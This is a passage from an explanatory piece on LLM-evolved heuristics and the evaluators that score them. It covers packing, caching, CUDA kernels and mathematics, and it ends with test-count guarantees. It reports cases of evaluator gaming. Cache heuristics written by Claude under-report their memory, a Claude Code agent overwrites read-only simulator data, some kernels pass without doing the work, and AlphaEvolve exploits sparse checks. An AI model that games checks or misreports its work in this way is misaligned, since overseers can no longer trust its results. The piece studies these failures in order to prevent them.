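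Liu and colleagues tested the packing heuristics on 60 datasets, with five distributions of item sizes, four bin capacities and three list lengths. This table gives the percentage of wasted bins for 5,000 items and a capacity of 200:

| Method | Uniform | Normal | Lognormal | Exponential | Triangular | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best Fit | 1.72 | 2.80 | 1.91 | 0.30 | 3.01 | 1.95 |
| EoH | 5.18 | 6.31 | 1.32 | 5.30 | 5.77 | 4.78 |
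| ReEvo | 5.47 | 6.54 | 0.71 | 3.01 | 3.22 | 3.79 |
| EoH-S, best single heuristic | 2.32 | 3.01 | 1.33 | 0.44 | 2.04 | 1.83 |
| RAISE, ε = 0.002 | 1.95 | 2.91 | 1.25 | 0.31 | 1.92 | 1.67 |

RAISE greatly improved on EoH and ReEvo, which had evolved on the same five problems, but its lead over Best Fit was much smaller. Averaged over all 60 datasets, RAISE wasted 1.95 per cent and Best Fit about 2.10 per cent. On lists of 1,000 items, Best Fit did better than RAISE at three of the four capacities.

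Even that lead is probably slightly overstated, because the researchers tried four values of ε and 0.002 was the best on these same tests. With ε at 0.001 or 0.005, RAISE did worse than Best Fit in the setting shown in the table. They also report a 19-fold improvement over EoH on the exponential distribution, but Best Fit, at 0.30 per cent, is almost 18 times better than EoH there.

The effect of the distance limit is also unclear. The paper gives nearly the same description of two versions of RAISE without the limit, but one wasted 2.01 per cent on average and the other 5.96 per cent.

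Ordinary evolved heuristics did not always fail on new distributions. On lognormal item sizes, EoH and ReEvo beat Best Fit, and ReEvo also beat RAISE. In job scheduling, heuristics that EoH evolved on uniform processing times did much better than three standard scheduling rules across five kinds of distribution. RAISE improved on EoH by only 0.1 per cent with 10 machines and 1.2 per cent with 20.

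### Evolving problems and specialists together

*MOSAIC* (Gungordu, Xiong and Fekri, 2026) combines evolving problems with a set of specialist heuristics. Its software sorts problems into a grid by measurable features, such as how the distances between cities are distributed. Each cell holds a few sample problems and the heuristic that does best on them.

The software repeatedly picks two heuristics from distant parts of the grid. A language model writes a program that generates problems on which one heuristic does much better than the other, and an evolutionary search increases the difference. A decision tree, which is a series of yes-or-no questions about the features, then identifies where each heuristic does better. The language model uses notes on these differences to write new heuristics, and the new problems fill more of the grid. Finally, the software uses separate validation problems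 to pick a small set of complementary heuristics.

Gungordu and colleagues tested the method on routing and on the knapsack problem, where the goal is to choose the most valuable set of items within a weight limit. They did not test bin packing. For the travelling salesman problem, they evolved heuristics on 50 cities and tested them on up to 200, in uniform, grid, ring and mixed layouts. With 200 cities and the newer of two language models, the best of five heuristics gave trips 10.96 per cent longer than the reference solutions, compared with 14.05 per cent for EoH-S and 27.84 per cent for a simple greedy rule.

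Larger problems were still difficult for the knapsack heuristics, which had evolved on 100 items. With the same language model, the best of three from MOSAIC fell 0.177 per cent short of the optimum on 500 items, worse than the greedy rule's 0.135 per cent. The best of five fell 0.118 per cent short.

The researchers also measured what each part of the method contributed on the travelling salesman problem. The full method had an average excess of 9.57 per cent. This rose to 10.24 per cent when they kept the problems fixed, and to 13.12 per cent when they replaced the grid with a single population that kept only the best heuristics overall. Keeping specialists therefore mattered more than evolving the problems, at least in this experiment.

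### Evolving for new combinations of constraints

All these tests changed only the data and kept the same kind of problem. *Multi-Task Evolution for Zero-Shot Cross-Problem Generalization Using LLMs* (Xie, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents MECo, a method that evolves heuristics on problems with one extra constraint each and then tests them on problems with other combinations of constraints.

In delivery routing, for example, the four constraints were time windows, limits on route length, collections as well as deliveries, and routes that need not return to the depot. Each can be present or absent, giving 16 problems. MECo trained on the four problems with a single constraint and was tested on the other 12, which were the basic problem with no extra constraint and the 11 combinations of two or more. A second set of experiments did the same for job scheduling.

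MECo keeps a separate population of heuristics for each training problem. To choose which populations to combine, it measures how much worse one population's heuristics perform on the other's problem, and it favours pairs where the drop is small. Finally, it selects four complementary heuristics and makes no further changes to them.

On the 12 unseen routing problems, the average distance was 22.11 for MECo, 22.55 for the best of eight earlier evolved methods and 23.69 for the better of two standard rules. The difference between MECo and the best earlier evolved method is within the variation between runs, and each method ran only three times. The evidence is stronger in scheduling, where Xie and colleagues added MECo's way of combining populations to EoH and ReEvo, ran each version ten times, and found statistically significant improvements on unseen problems.

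All eight earlier methods also beat both standard rules on average on the unseen routing problems, so their heuristics generalised to some extent without MECo. But each evolved method's result on a problem came from whichever of its four heuristics did best on it, and a user would have to try them to find out which one that was. The software also blocked any step that would break a constraint, so these tests measured only the heuristics' efficiency and not whether they would satisfy the constraints unaided.

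The results for EoH-S, RAISE, MOSAIC and MECo all come from the teams that designed these methods. EoH-S is also a baseline in the other three papers, with mixed results. It was usually the strongest baseline in MOSAIC's tests on the travelling salesman problem, but on MECo's unseen routing problems, three of the seven other earlier methods beat it.

### Complex programs that generalised well

FS1 did best of the five packing rules in the 2025 re-test, although it contains about 20 evolved constants. The worst was FSW, which has only five constants in a few lines of code. These results do not support the idea that shorter programs generalise better because they have fewer constants to fit to their tests.

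*Evolutionary Search for Automated Design of Uncertainty Quantification Methods* (Seleznyov, Korbut and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for evolved programs that use a language model's internal signals to estimate how likely a claim is to be false. The search scored candidates on one dataset of claims, and the researchers also tested the results on eight others. The best evolved programs did significantly better than the strongest hand-designed method on six of the nine datasets and tied on one.

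The prompt told the language model to use at most three features of the signals. An open model from OpenAI kept to that limit, but Anthropic's Claude models typically used 10 to 30, and the best program was a weighted sum of 36 features. The Claude programs still generalised better. Seleznyov and colleagues suggest that a language model's prior knowledge leads it to choose features that make sense in general, so extra features do less harm than statistical theory predicts.

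The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of complexity, because the longer programs also came from different models. More complexity reliably led to better results with only two of the Claude models. The programs also gained little on a related task, deciding which answers to withhold in areas such as translation, summarising and mathematics. The program that had been best at checking claims scored 54.3 on this task, while the simple method the search started from scored 54.4.

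## Requirements that the evaluator did not check

The packing rules that failed in Sim and colleagues' tests did so on problems unlike those they had evolved on. An evaluator can also leave out a whole requirement, often one so obvious to the designer that nobody thinks to score it. A solution can then be wrong even on the inputs the evaluator used.

Lehman and colleagues describe how researchers tried to fix a faulty sorting program with GenProg, a program-repair tool. The tests checked whether the output was in order, but not whether it contained the numbers from the input. GenProg made the program return an empty list, which counted as being in order. Testing the program on more lists would not have exposed the fault.

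### What a cache heuristic does

A cache is a small, fast store for data that a computer may soon need again. If a requested object is in the cache (a hit), the computer can read it quickly. If not (a miss), the computer fetches it from slower storage and puts a copy in the cache. When the cache is full, the computer uses a heuristic to choose which object to remove.

The simplest heuristic, FIFO (first in, first out), removes the object that entered the cache earliest. Another, LRU, removes the least recently used one. The table shows five requests to caches of different sizes:

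| Request | FIFO, room for two | LRU, room for two | FIFO, room for three |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Miss | Miss | Miss |
| B | Miss | Miss | Miss |
| A | Hit | Hit | Hit |
| C | Miss, removes A | Miss, removes B | Miss |
| A | Miss | Hit | Hit |

In a cache with room for two objects, removing the least recently used object (LRU) gets one more hit than removing the one that was added first (FIFO). But FIFO with room for three objects does just as well as LRU with room for two, so if an evaluator counts only hits and misses, a rule can score better just because it uses more space.

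### Fifty heuristics that under-reported their memory

*VULCAN* (Dwivedula, Saxena and colleagues, 2027) describes an experiment in which the language model Claude Opus 4.5 evolved heuristics for the cache simulator libCacheSim. The search used much the same loop as the packing experiments and produced one heuristic in each of fifty rounds. The evaluator ran each heuristic on ten recordings of real storage requests and measured how often the cache missed.

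A heuristic may store data about each object, such as how often programs have requested it, and this data also takes up memory. libCacheSim relies on the heuristic to report how many bytes it uses per object, then uses that figure to decide whether another object will fit. According to the paper's appendix, all fifty heuristics reported too few bytes. The main text gives an example in which heuristics reported 16 bytes per object but used up to 40.

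Suppose a cache has 16,240 bytes and every object is 100 bytes long. If a heuristic keeps 40 bytes of notes per object and reports them correctly, the cache can hold 116 objects. If it reports only 16 bytes, the cache can hold 140 objects, which really take up 19,600 bytes including the notes. The advantage is smaller for larger objects, and at 4,000 bytes each, the same false report makes room for only about 0.6 per cent more of them.

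The evaluator measured an improvement of 3 to 5.1 per cent over FIFO, and Dwivedula and colleagues attribute part of this to under-reported memory use. The evaluator missed the fault because it used the figure each heuristic reported instead of measuring the memory itself. More recordings would not have revealed the fault, since the figure was already wrong on all ten.

Selection was unlikely to remove the fault either, because a heuristic that reported its memory correctly would have held fewer objects and probably scored lower. Since all fifty heuristics had the fault, it may have begun as an ordinary programming mistake by the language model, but the fitness function rewarded it.

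How much the under-reporting contributed is unclear because the main text gives a different account. It says that "several" heuristics under-reported, including the best one, and that after the researchers corrected them by hand, the best heuristic improved on FIFO by 1.2 to 13.66 per cent. Removing an unfair advantage should not raise the top figure from 5.1 to 13.66 per cent, so the two accounts probably describe different runs or measurements. The main text still suggests that some of the improvement was real.

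Some heuristics also had memory-safety faults, errors in memory use that could cause crashes or corrupt data. These heuristics passed because the tests ran only some of the possible paths through the code and omitted the conditions that would have exposed the faults. The false memory figures, by contrast, affected every test.

### A more capable agent

Dwivedula and colleagues repeated the experiment with Claude Code, an agent that could read the simulator's source code and run commands. According to the appendix, the agent's ten heuristics scored 36.4 to 46.8 per cent better than FIFO, and none under-reported its memory. But several, including the best, overwrote data that the simulator allows heuristics to read but not change.

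The second-best heuristic had a bug that could free the same memory twice. libCacheSim can remove an object in two ways, and the bug was in the one the evaluator never used.

The main text again gives different figures, with the best of the ten heuristics improving on FIFO by 0.2 to 23 per cent. In both accounts, the more capable agent still broke rules the evaluator did not enforce.

### Taking memory management away from the heuristic

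The researchers limited what the language model could write instead of adding a check for each fault they found, because the next heuristic might have had a different fault.

In the first attempt, LRU picked eight objects and the evolved code could only choose which of them to remove. None of the resulting heuristics had memory-safety faults, but the best improved on FIFO by 0.05 to 7.76 per cent, almost the same as plain LRU's 0.04 to 7.53 per cent.

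Their main system, Vulcan, gives the model more freedom. For a cache, the model writes a function that scores each object by features such as its size, age and number of requests. The cache removes the object with the lowest score. Developers write the code that stores objects, removes them and records requests, which took 74 lines for this task. If the scoring function needs a history, such as a moving average, the model selects a ready-made component from a library. The evolved function therefore keeps no memory of its own that it could report incorrectly.

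The model has to write the function in Anvil, a small programming language that leaves out several ordinary features. These omissions guarantee three properties:

- **Memory safety:** Anvil has no pointers or arrays, so a program cannot reach memory it should not use.
- **No memory leaks:** a program cannot reserve memory, so it cannot gradually use up more and more.
- **Termination:** every loop has a fixed limit and a function cannot call itself, so every program eventually finishes.

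The Anvil compiler rejects any program that uses a forbidden feature. This check covers every possible input, including inputs that lead to code no test would have run.

Anvil programs can call library components written in C++, and the three properties are guaranteed only if those components have them too. Developers still have to check the library, but only once, instead of checking every evolved heuristic.

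### How well the restricted heuristics worked

Dwivedula and colleagues tested Vulcan on eight recordings from companies such as Microsoft, Meta and Twitter. They used two cache sizes and either equal or varied object sizes, which made 32 cases, and evolved a separate heuristic for each. The search used the first million requests of a recording. The final test used the whole recording, including the requests used for selection.

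The evolved heuristics beat all nine existing methods in two cases and came in the top three in 13. In one Twitter case, the evolved heuristic missed 35.4 per cent of requests, compared with 73.4 per cent for SIEVE, a recent human-designed method. But simulations took on average 13.4 times as long with the evolved heuristics as with FIFO, and only 1.1 times as long with SIEVE.

The paper doesn't compare restricted and unrestricted search on these 32 cases, but it does on another task, scheduling jobs on cheap cloud computers that the provider can withdraw at any time. Vulcan's scheduler saved 1.7 times as much money as the one from an unrestricted search in a version with one region, and about 7 per cent less in a version with several. The restrictions therefore did little harm on this task, and may have helped by giving the search less code to explore.

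### A lens, carbon atoms and digital organisms

Fitness functions omitted obvious requirements long before language models wrote the candidates. Lehman and colleagues describe an evolved optical system that performed twice as well as two designs that researchers in an earlier study had identified as probably the best possible. It met every formal specification, but one of its lenses was more than 20 metres thick. A limit on thickness would have ruled it out. The requirements for NASA's evolved antenna did include a size limit.

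William Punch and a group of physicists searched for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms. Their fitness function used a well-tested model of the forces between atoms. The search found an arrangement with very low energy by putting all the atoms at the same point, which is physically impossible.

An invented formula, of a type used in molecular simulation, shows how a model can work at ordinary distances and fail at very short ones. Let the energy of two atoms at distance r be:

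E(r) = 10,000 × e^(−4r) − 100/r⁶

| Distance r | Energy E(r) |
|---|---|
| 3 | −0.08 |
| 2 | 1.8 |
| 1 | 83 |
| 0.1 | about −100 million |

As the distance between the atoms shrinks from 3 to 1, the energy rises, as it should. At very short distances, the second term dominates and the energy falls without limit. A physicist who studies only realistic arrangements will never notice this, but a search for the lowest energy will move into this region as soon as a mutation puts two atoms close enough together.

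The physicists working with Punch changed their model so that atoms could not share a point. The search then found another low-energy arrangement that broke a different physical law, and the physicists ended the collaboration.

Charles Ofria's digital organisms first exploited the constant inputs of his test environment. When he varied the inputs, they got past the test by doing the tasks that sped up their replication only some of the time. Repeating the test would have made this harder but not impossible. An organism that does a task half the time has about one chance in a thousand of avoiding it in ten separate tests, but one that does it a tenth of the time has a 35 per cent chance. Ofria's final fix worked because it measured replication in the population itself, where the requirement applied.

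These stories do not show how often evolutionary searches fail in this way. Lehman and colleagues chose 32 anecdotes from 90 submissions for what they call a "greatest hits" collection of surprising results. Uneventful successes were unlikely to be included, although some anecdotes describe valid solutions that worked better than expected.

### Fast programs that skipped the work

Developers of recent evolutionary coding systems have reported similar faults in their evaluators. In February 2025, Sakana AI announced a system that used language models and evolution to write faster CUDA kernels, small programs that run on graphics processors. The company claimed some ran 10 to 100 times as fast as standard code. Outsiders could not reproduce the results, and Sakana then acknowledged that a memory flaw in the evaluator had let some kernels avoid the correctness check, according to *Sakana AI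 Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025).

The original report by Lange and others at Sakana called the collection of kernels "A Verified CUDA Kernel Dataset", but the affected kernels had only passed a faulty evaluator.

The same weakness affected other users of KernelBench, a public set of kernel-writing tasks. Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* lists programs that passed without doing the intended work. Some called existing library functions instead of computing the result in a new kernel, and others did nothing and relied on what was already in memory.

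In September 2025, Lange, Sun and colleagues reported in *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* that a new version of their system achieved an average speed-up of 3.13 times on 200 KernelBench tasks. When they excluded tasks with known flaws, the average fell to 1.49 times. Some of the flawed tasks had very small correct outputs. If every correct output is below 0.00001 and the evaluator accepts errors of that size, a program that always outputs zero will pass.

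KernelBench also tested each program on only one input configuration. Lange and colleagues built a new benchmark that varies the inputs and starting states, and their system still produced kernels up to 2.5 times as fast as the standard code on some tasks.

Language models were also used to screen kernels for errors before the kernels were run. On sets of only 30 kernels, these checks were right 73 to 82 per cent of the time, depending on the type of error. The checks are useful for deciding which kernels to test first, but too unreliable to replace the tests.

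### Checking mathematical results

Mathematicians have a stricter standard of correctness, which can make an evaluator's faults easier to recognise. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) applied AlphaEvolve, the successor to FunSearch, to 67 problems. It matched the best known result on most of them and improved on it in several. But it sometimes exploited faults in the evaluator, for example when a problem required a function to be positive everywhere but the evaluator checked it only at separate points.

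Suppose a function must never be negative, but the evaluator checks it only at whole numbers. The function x² − 5x + 6 passes, since its values from x = 0 to x = 5 are 6, 2, 0, 0, 2 and 6. But at x = 2.5 it is −0.25. Checking more points would catch this function, but a search could find another that is negative between the new points. Algebra can check every x at once, since the function equals (x − 2.5)² − 0.25 and its minimum is therefore −0.25.

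Computer arithmetic can also introduce errors. Lehman and colleagues describe a search for ways to brake aircraft landing on a ship. Some solutions produced forces so large that the simulator could not store the number and recorded zero instead, so they earned a perfect score for gentle braking. Exact arithmetic, which uses as many digits as a number needs, prevents this error. It is slower, and it can't correct a formula that leaves something out.

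Independent re-checking can catch errors that the evaluator shares with the search. Georgiev and colleagues used it on the problem of finding the smallest possible Kakeya sets, which are sets of points that contain a line in every direction. In the three-dimensional version, the space is a grid with p points along each side, where p is prime, and lines that leave one side re-enter at the opposite one.

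AlphaEvolve found a construction for primes that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. Its size is:

p³/4 + 7p²/8 − 1/8

For p = 5, the formula gives 53 of the grid's 125 points, which matches a direct count of the points in the construction. Georgiev and colleagues used another AI system, Deep Think, to derive formulas and proofs for constructions like this. They then compared the formulas with computed sizes for several primes. Agreement made them more confident, but it could not rule out an error at a larger prime.

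In one case, a third system, AlphaProof, wrote the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every logical step. The result therefore no longer depended on AlphaEvolve's evaluator or Deep Think being right.

In four dimensions, the proof was too difficult for AlphaProof, and there was no exact formula to compare with the computed sizes, so the mathematicians had to check the proof by hand.

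### What a formal proof covers

A formal proof can cover infinitely many cases, but it proves only that the requirements in the specification are met. If the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list provably meets it. Requiring the output to contain exactly the same numbers as the input rules out that program, but still allows one that takes a year to finish. Similarly, a proof that a Kakeya construction works and has a certain size doesn't prove that it is the smallest possible.

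Anvil's guarantees have the same limitation. A function that gives every object a score of zero is memory-safe, leaks no memory and always finishes. Dwivedula and colleagues started one search from such a function, in a task where it did nothing. Evolution still had to find a useful function, and tests had to measure how useful it was.

A program that is guaranteed to finish can still take a long time, as with a loop limited to a trillion steps. The cache evaluator therefore stopped any heuristic that ran for more than 100 seconds.

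The three properties also do not include correct reporting of memory, a requirement that all fifty heuristics violated, according to the appendix. Vulcan keeps this task out of the evolved function, but the developers' own code must still report memory correctly.

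## What a number of passed tests can guarantee

Most evolved solutions come without a formal proof, so engineers have to rely on tests. Passed tests can still support a precise guarantee if engineers draw the test conditions at random from a fixed distribution, such as the mix of orders a shop receives. The guarantee puts an upper limit on the failure rate, which is the probability that the solution fails on another condition drawn the same way.

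A finished solution must pass 299 new tests without a single failure to show with 95 per cent confidence that its failure rate is below 1 per cent. If an evolutionary search has been using the same tests to select its candidates, the number required can rise to about 125,000.

### One finished solution and 299 new tests

A solution that fails on 1 per cent of conditions passes one random test with probability 0.99, two with probability 0.99 × 0.99, and N with probability 0.99ᴺ. A solution with a higher failure rate is even less likely to pass them all. To keep the chance of accepting such a solution to 5 per cent, N must satisfy:

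0.99ᴺ ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms gives N ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 = 298.07, so the smallest whole number is 299.

At 95 per cent confidence, the number of passed tests needed is roughly 3 divided by the highest failure rate allowed, so a limit of 0.1 per cent takes about 3,000 tests. Raising the confidence adds fewer tests than lowering the limit does. With the limit at 1 per cent, going from 95 to 99.999 per cent confidence raises the total from about 300 tests to 1,146.

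Jakobi's maze robot turned the right way in all 60 of its real trials. By the same formula, its failure rate would be below about 4.9 per cent if the trials were independent random draws from the conditions of use, but they weren't quite, because Jakobi chose the three corridor widths himself. Similarly, 299 tones are a large sample, but playing them all to one chip doesn't show how often other chips would fail.

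The 95 per cent is the chance that a bad solution fails at least one test, not the chance that a solution that passes them all is good. Suppose a workshop produces 1,000 solutions, of which 10 never fail and 990 fail on 1 per cent of conditions. All 10 good solutions will pass 299 tests, but so will about 49 of the bad ones, by luck. About five in six of those that pass will therefore be bad.

### Choosing among 250,000 candidates

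Thompson's search made about 250,000 evaluations. If all the candidates in such a search had a failure rate of 1 per cent and each faced 299 new random tests, more than 12,000 would pass all of them by luck. If the search picked one of these, its passing would not be evidence that it was good.

To prevent this, each candidate needs more tests. The chance that at least one bad candidate passes is at most the sum of the separate chances, which is 250,000 × 0.99ᴺ. Since 0.99ᴺ is slightly less than e^(−0.01N), it is enough that:

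250,000 × e^(−0.01N) ≤ 0.05

Dividing by 0.05 and taking logarithms gives:

N ≥ (ln 250,000 + ln 20) / 0.01 = (12.429 + 2.996) / 0.01 = 1,542.5

Each candidate therefore needs 1,543 tests. This is only about five times as many as a single solution needs, because the required number of tests grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates. But running new tests for every candidate would take about 386 million tests in all.

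Checking only the finished solution takes far fewer tests. The search can use any tests, and the engineers then give its final solution 299 new ones. If it fails, they can search again, but each attempt needs new tests, and the number of tests must account for the repeated attempts. With up to ten attempts, the same formula gives (ln 10 + ln 20) / 0.01, or 530 tests per attempt.

### Why reusing tests costs so much

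If someone wrote down 250,000 candidates before drawing any tests, the same 1,543 tests could be used for all of them, because the sum of the separate chances is a valid upper limit whether or not the candidates share tests. An evolutionary search breaks the condition that the candidates are fixed before the tests are drawn. It breeds each generation from the candidates that did well on the tests, so different tests would have produced different candidates.

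In an extreme case, a candidate could use 1,800 bits to store the right answers to 1,800 yes-or-no tests. A search that keeps reusing those tests could fill in the answers one at a time until the candidate had a perfect score, even if it only guessed on everything else. A few new tests would be enough to reveal the guessing.

One way to get a guarantee despite the reuse is to count every candidate the search might have produced, since that list doesn't depend on the tests. Thompson's circuits were strings of 1,800 bits, so there are 2¹⁸⁰⁰ of them, and the requirement becomes:

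2¹⁸⁰⁰ × e^(−0.01N) ≤ 0.05

N ≥ (1800 × ln 2 + ln 20) / 0.01 = (1,247.665 + 2.996) / 0.01 = 125,066.1

That makes 125,067 tests, or about 69 for every bit in the string. At half a second per test, the length of one of Thompson's tones, testing one candidate would take more than 17 hours. The 299 tests of a finished circuit would take two and a half minutes.

The figure of 125,067 tests is enough for any search, even in the worst case, but it is not an estimate of how many a real search needs. It includes strings that no search would ever reach, and it counts circuits separately even if they behave identically. Thompson's evaluator played only ten tones to each candidate, yet the finished circuit also worked at many frequencies that were not used during evolution.

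A search with fewer possible results needs fewer tests. The search for a ten-input AND could produce only 1,023 functions, for which the formula gives 993 tests. Mambrini and Oliveto's result implies that this search needs more than about 100, so the true number is between the two.

The formula also ignores any tendency of the search to favour sensible solutions. Seleznyov and colleagues attribute such a tendency to a language model's prior knowledge. They point out that the usual explanations for why large neural networks generalise depend on gradient-based training, so they don't apply to evolved programs. Their own explanation doesn't yet provide a number for the formula.

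### Limiting what the search learns from the tests

Reusing tests weakens their guarantee less when the search gets less information from them. *Certified Long-Horizon Code Agent Evolution via Validation-Gated Skill Optimization* (2026) applies this to a coding agent that revises its own collection of skills. Results on the same set of validation tasks determine whether each revision is accepted. If all other random choices are fixed in advance, the course of the search depends only on which revisions were accepted, so the possible results can be counted.

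For example, suppose the agent proposes 100 revisions and may have at most five accepted. There are about 79.4 million ways to choose up to five proposals, and each leads to one possible final state. If the final agent must pass every test, the formula gives (ln 79,400,000 + ln 20) / 0.01, or about 2,119 tests. The paper's theorem is more general because it uses measured gains instead of perfect scores. The calculation fails if the agent also sees which tasks it got wrong, because it could then respond in many more ways.

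*PACE* (2026) uses a different check for agents that modify themselves. It runs the old and new versions on the same tasks and ignores any task where they do equally well. A running score starts at 1 and, with a stake of one half, is multiplied by 1.5 each time only the new version is right and by 0.5 each time only the old one is. The new version replaces the old one if the score reaches 20.

Eight wins in a row would bring the score to at least 20, as would ten wins and one loss. If the new version is no better than the old one, the score does not grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. Testing can therefore stop as soon as the score reaches 20.

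This 5 per cent limit applies to each decision separately, so 100 useless revisions could produce up to five false acceptances on average. The check also shows only that one version is better than another, so an agent could improve many times and still fail far more than 1 per cent of the time.

*Where Autonomy Belongs* (2026) measured the effect of letting program-evolving systems read the evaluator's source code, including its fixed test cases. On signal-processing tasks, access to the code raised scores on the original tests by 0.093 on average, but by only 0.009 on new kinds of signal and noise. On a circle-packing problem, it changed the score by less than 1 per cent. The evaluator there scored the one arrangement the researchers wanted, so a solution could not fail on other cases. The experiment covered three systems with three runs per setting, so the exact figures are uncertain.

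### When use differs from testing

All these guarantees apply to conditions drawn from the same distribution as the tests. If the distribution changes, the passed tests may still set an upper limit on the failure rate, provided no condition is much more common in use than in testing.

Let p(c) be the probability of condition c in testing and q(c) its probability in use. Suppose q(c) is at most w × p(c) for every c. The failure rate in use is the sum of q(c) over the conditions on which the solution fails. Each term is at most w × p(c), so the sum is at most w times the failure rate in testing.

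For example, suppose a sensor fails in 1 per cent of test conditions but in 20 per cent of real use. Then w is 20, and a 1 per cent limit on the solution's failure rate in testing becomes a 20 per cent limit in use. The solution reaches that limit if it fails exactly when the sensor does. To guarantee a failure rate below 1 per cent in use, the engineers would have to show a rate below 0.05 per cent in testing, which takes 5,990 tests.

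Testing the two situations separately takes fewer tests. If a solution passes 368 random tests with a working sensor and 368 with a failed one, 736 in all, the engineers can be 95 per cent confident that its failure rate is below 1 per cent in both situations. This result holds however often the sensor fails, but the engineers have to know in advance that sensor failure matters.

If a condition occurs in use but had zero probability of appearing in testing, no value of w is large enough, and the tests give no limit. Passing a million packing problems with item sizes from 20 to 100 does not guarantee anything about items of size 15. Likewise, testing a chip only at room temperature does not guarantee that it will work at 60°C.

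Random tests can also miss a condition that could have appeared in them. A condition with a probability of 0.1 per cent will be absent from 299 random tests about 74 per cent of the time. The 1 per cent limit on the failure rate still holds, because complete failure under that condition would add only 0.1 percentage points. But that limit may not be enough if the failure would be a disaster.

### Searching for failures

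Engineers can search for conditions that make the solution fail, as Hillis did with his evolving tests, instead of drawing conditions at random. Suppose an aircraft controller fails only in strong crosswinds that make up 0.1 per cent of conditions. Random testing would need about 1,000 tests on average to find a failure. A search that keeps increasing the wind as long as the landings get rougher might need only a few dozen.

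A single failure found in this way proves that the solution can fail. It doesn't show how often the solution fails, because the search targeted failures.

If the search finds no failure, how strong that evidence is depends on how likely the search was to find one. The crosswind search works because landings get rougher as it nears the failure, which guides it there. A sorting network that fails on only one of the 65,536 zero-one lists sorts all the others correctly, so a search guided by failures would do no better than picking lists at random. Engineers can test a sorting network on every list, but few other tasks allow this.

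Engineers can measure how well a search finds faults by planting known faults and counting how many it finds. The result is only a rough guide, since real faults may be harder to find than planted ones. If the engineers repair the solution after each failure, they need new random tests to calculate its failure rate.

### The scenario approach

Some methods let engineers use the same tests to design a solution and to guarantee its performance, without counting every possible solution. Suppose a company wants the weakest shelf that will hold its parcels, because that is the cheapest. It weighs 299 random parcels and builds a shelf just strong enough for the heaviest. More than 1 per cent of future parcels can be too heavy only if all 299 were lighter than the heaviest 1 per cent, and the chance of that is 0.99²⁹⁹, or just under 5 per cent. Although the company fitted the shelf to the tests,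 it needed no more of them than it would have needed to give a finished design the same guarantee.

This works because only one parcel, the heaviest, determined the design. Campi and Garatti, in *The Exact Feasibility of Randomized Solutions of Uncertain Convex Programs*, prove a general version for designs described by several numbers. Engineers draw N conditions, which the theory calls scenarios, and find the cheapest design that meets the requirement under all of them. If the design has d adjustable numbers, the probability that its failure rate exceeds ε is at most:

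β = sum, for i from 0 to d − 1, of C(N,i) × εⁱ × (1 − ε)^(N−i)

C(N,i) is the number of ways to choose i conditions from N. With d = 1, the sum has only one term, (1 − ε)ᴺ, which again gives 299 tests. With two adjustable numbers the answer is 473, and with three it is 628.

The result needs three main assumptions:

- The conditions are independent draws from one distribution. The engineers don't need to know what it is.
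- The problem is convex, which means that any weighted average of two acceptable designs is also acceptable, and that the cost is a linear function of the adjustable numbers.
- Some design meets the requirement under all the sampled conditions, and there is a rule for choosing between equally good designs.

In a convex problem with d adjustable numbers, at most d of the sampled conditions determine the best design. Removing any of the others would leave the design unchanged, so they act much like held-out tests.

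Campi and Garatti give the example of drawing the narrowest possible strip around 1,650 random points on a graph by adjusting the strip's slope, height and width. Their formula guarantees, with 99.999 per cent confidence, that at least 99 per cent of future points will fall inside the strip. With ten adjustable numbers instead of three, the same guarantee requires 2,942 points, compared with 8,675 under an earlier formula.

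### Applying it to evolved solutions

Evolving a program or circuit is not usually a convex problem. The average of two working circuits is not a circuit, and any number of the tests may have influenced the result. In *A general scenario theory for non-convex optimization and decision making*, Campi, Garatti and Ramponi (2018) therefore calculate the guarantee after the solution is found. Their theory covers any fixed procedure that takes a set of conditions and returns a solution that passes them all, even if it is not the best one. An evolutionary search with a fixed random seed could qualify if it always reached a perfect score.

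The engineers look for a small subset of the N conditions that would have led the procedure to the same solution. If the subset has k members, the failure rate is at most:

ε(k) = 1 − (β / (N × C(N,k)))^(1/(N−k))

with confidence 1 − β. For N = 1,000 and a confidence of 99.9999 per cent, the limit is 5.4 per cent if six conditions are enough and 7.7 per cent if eleven are. If 500 are necessary, it is 76 per cent, which is nearly useless. Garatti (2024), in *Non-convex scenario optimization*, extends further results of this kind from convex problems to general ones.

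To find a suitable subset, Campi and colleagues suggest removing one condition at a time and running the procedure again. If the solution stays the same, the condition can be left out permanently. With 1,000 conditions and a two-week search like Thompson's, this would take 38 years. The method might also fail, because removing almost any test can change some candidate's score and therefore the rest of the search.

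A search can avoid both problems by using few of the conditions. The engineers draw 1,000 conditions but start the search with only a basic test. They run its solution through the 1,000 in order, add the first condition it fails to the search's tests, and restart the search with the same random seed. If the final solution passes all 1,000 and the search used only six of them, those six alone would have produced the same solution, so the limit of 5.4 per cent applies. The packing method RAISE also adds hard problems one at a time, but it constructs them instead of drawing them from a fixed distribution, so this guarantee would not cover it.

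If conditions are plentiful, ordinary held-out tests are better. A finished solution that passes 1,000 new tests has a failure rate below 1.4 per cent, with the same confidence. The scenario approach is more useful when data are scarce and engineers can't set any aside for testing.

Some problems have a structure that makes the guarantee much easier to calculate. *Robustness certificates in data-driven non-convex optimization with additively-uncertain constraints* (Gallo, Zoggia and colleagues, 2026) studies schedules for four power stations that must meet demand in each hour of the day. The problem is not convex, because a station is either on or off. But a schedule that meets the highest recorded demand in each hour also meets all the lower ones, so at most 24 of the recorded days constrain the schedule.

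The guarantee therefore applies to any schedule that meets all the recorded demands, whatever search produced it. The number of days can also be set in advance. By the formula, guaranteeing a failure rate below 1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence takes about 3,250 days of data.

Gallo and colleagues tested their method on 11 years of Spanish electricity demand. They used half the weekdays in each three-month period to make a schedule and the other half to measure how often it failed. The measured failure rate was always below the guaranteed limit. They worked with three months at a time because winter and summer demand have different distributions, so a guarantee based on June would not cover January. Calculating the guarantee took half a millisecond, compared with more than four and a half hours when they removed days one by one.

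### The cost of more and wider tests

Averaging over more tests makes a score more accurate, but slowly. As Jin and Branke explain, the typical error falls with the square root of the number of tests, so halving it takes four times as many. Their survey describes several ways to save tests during a search:

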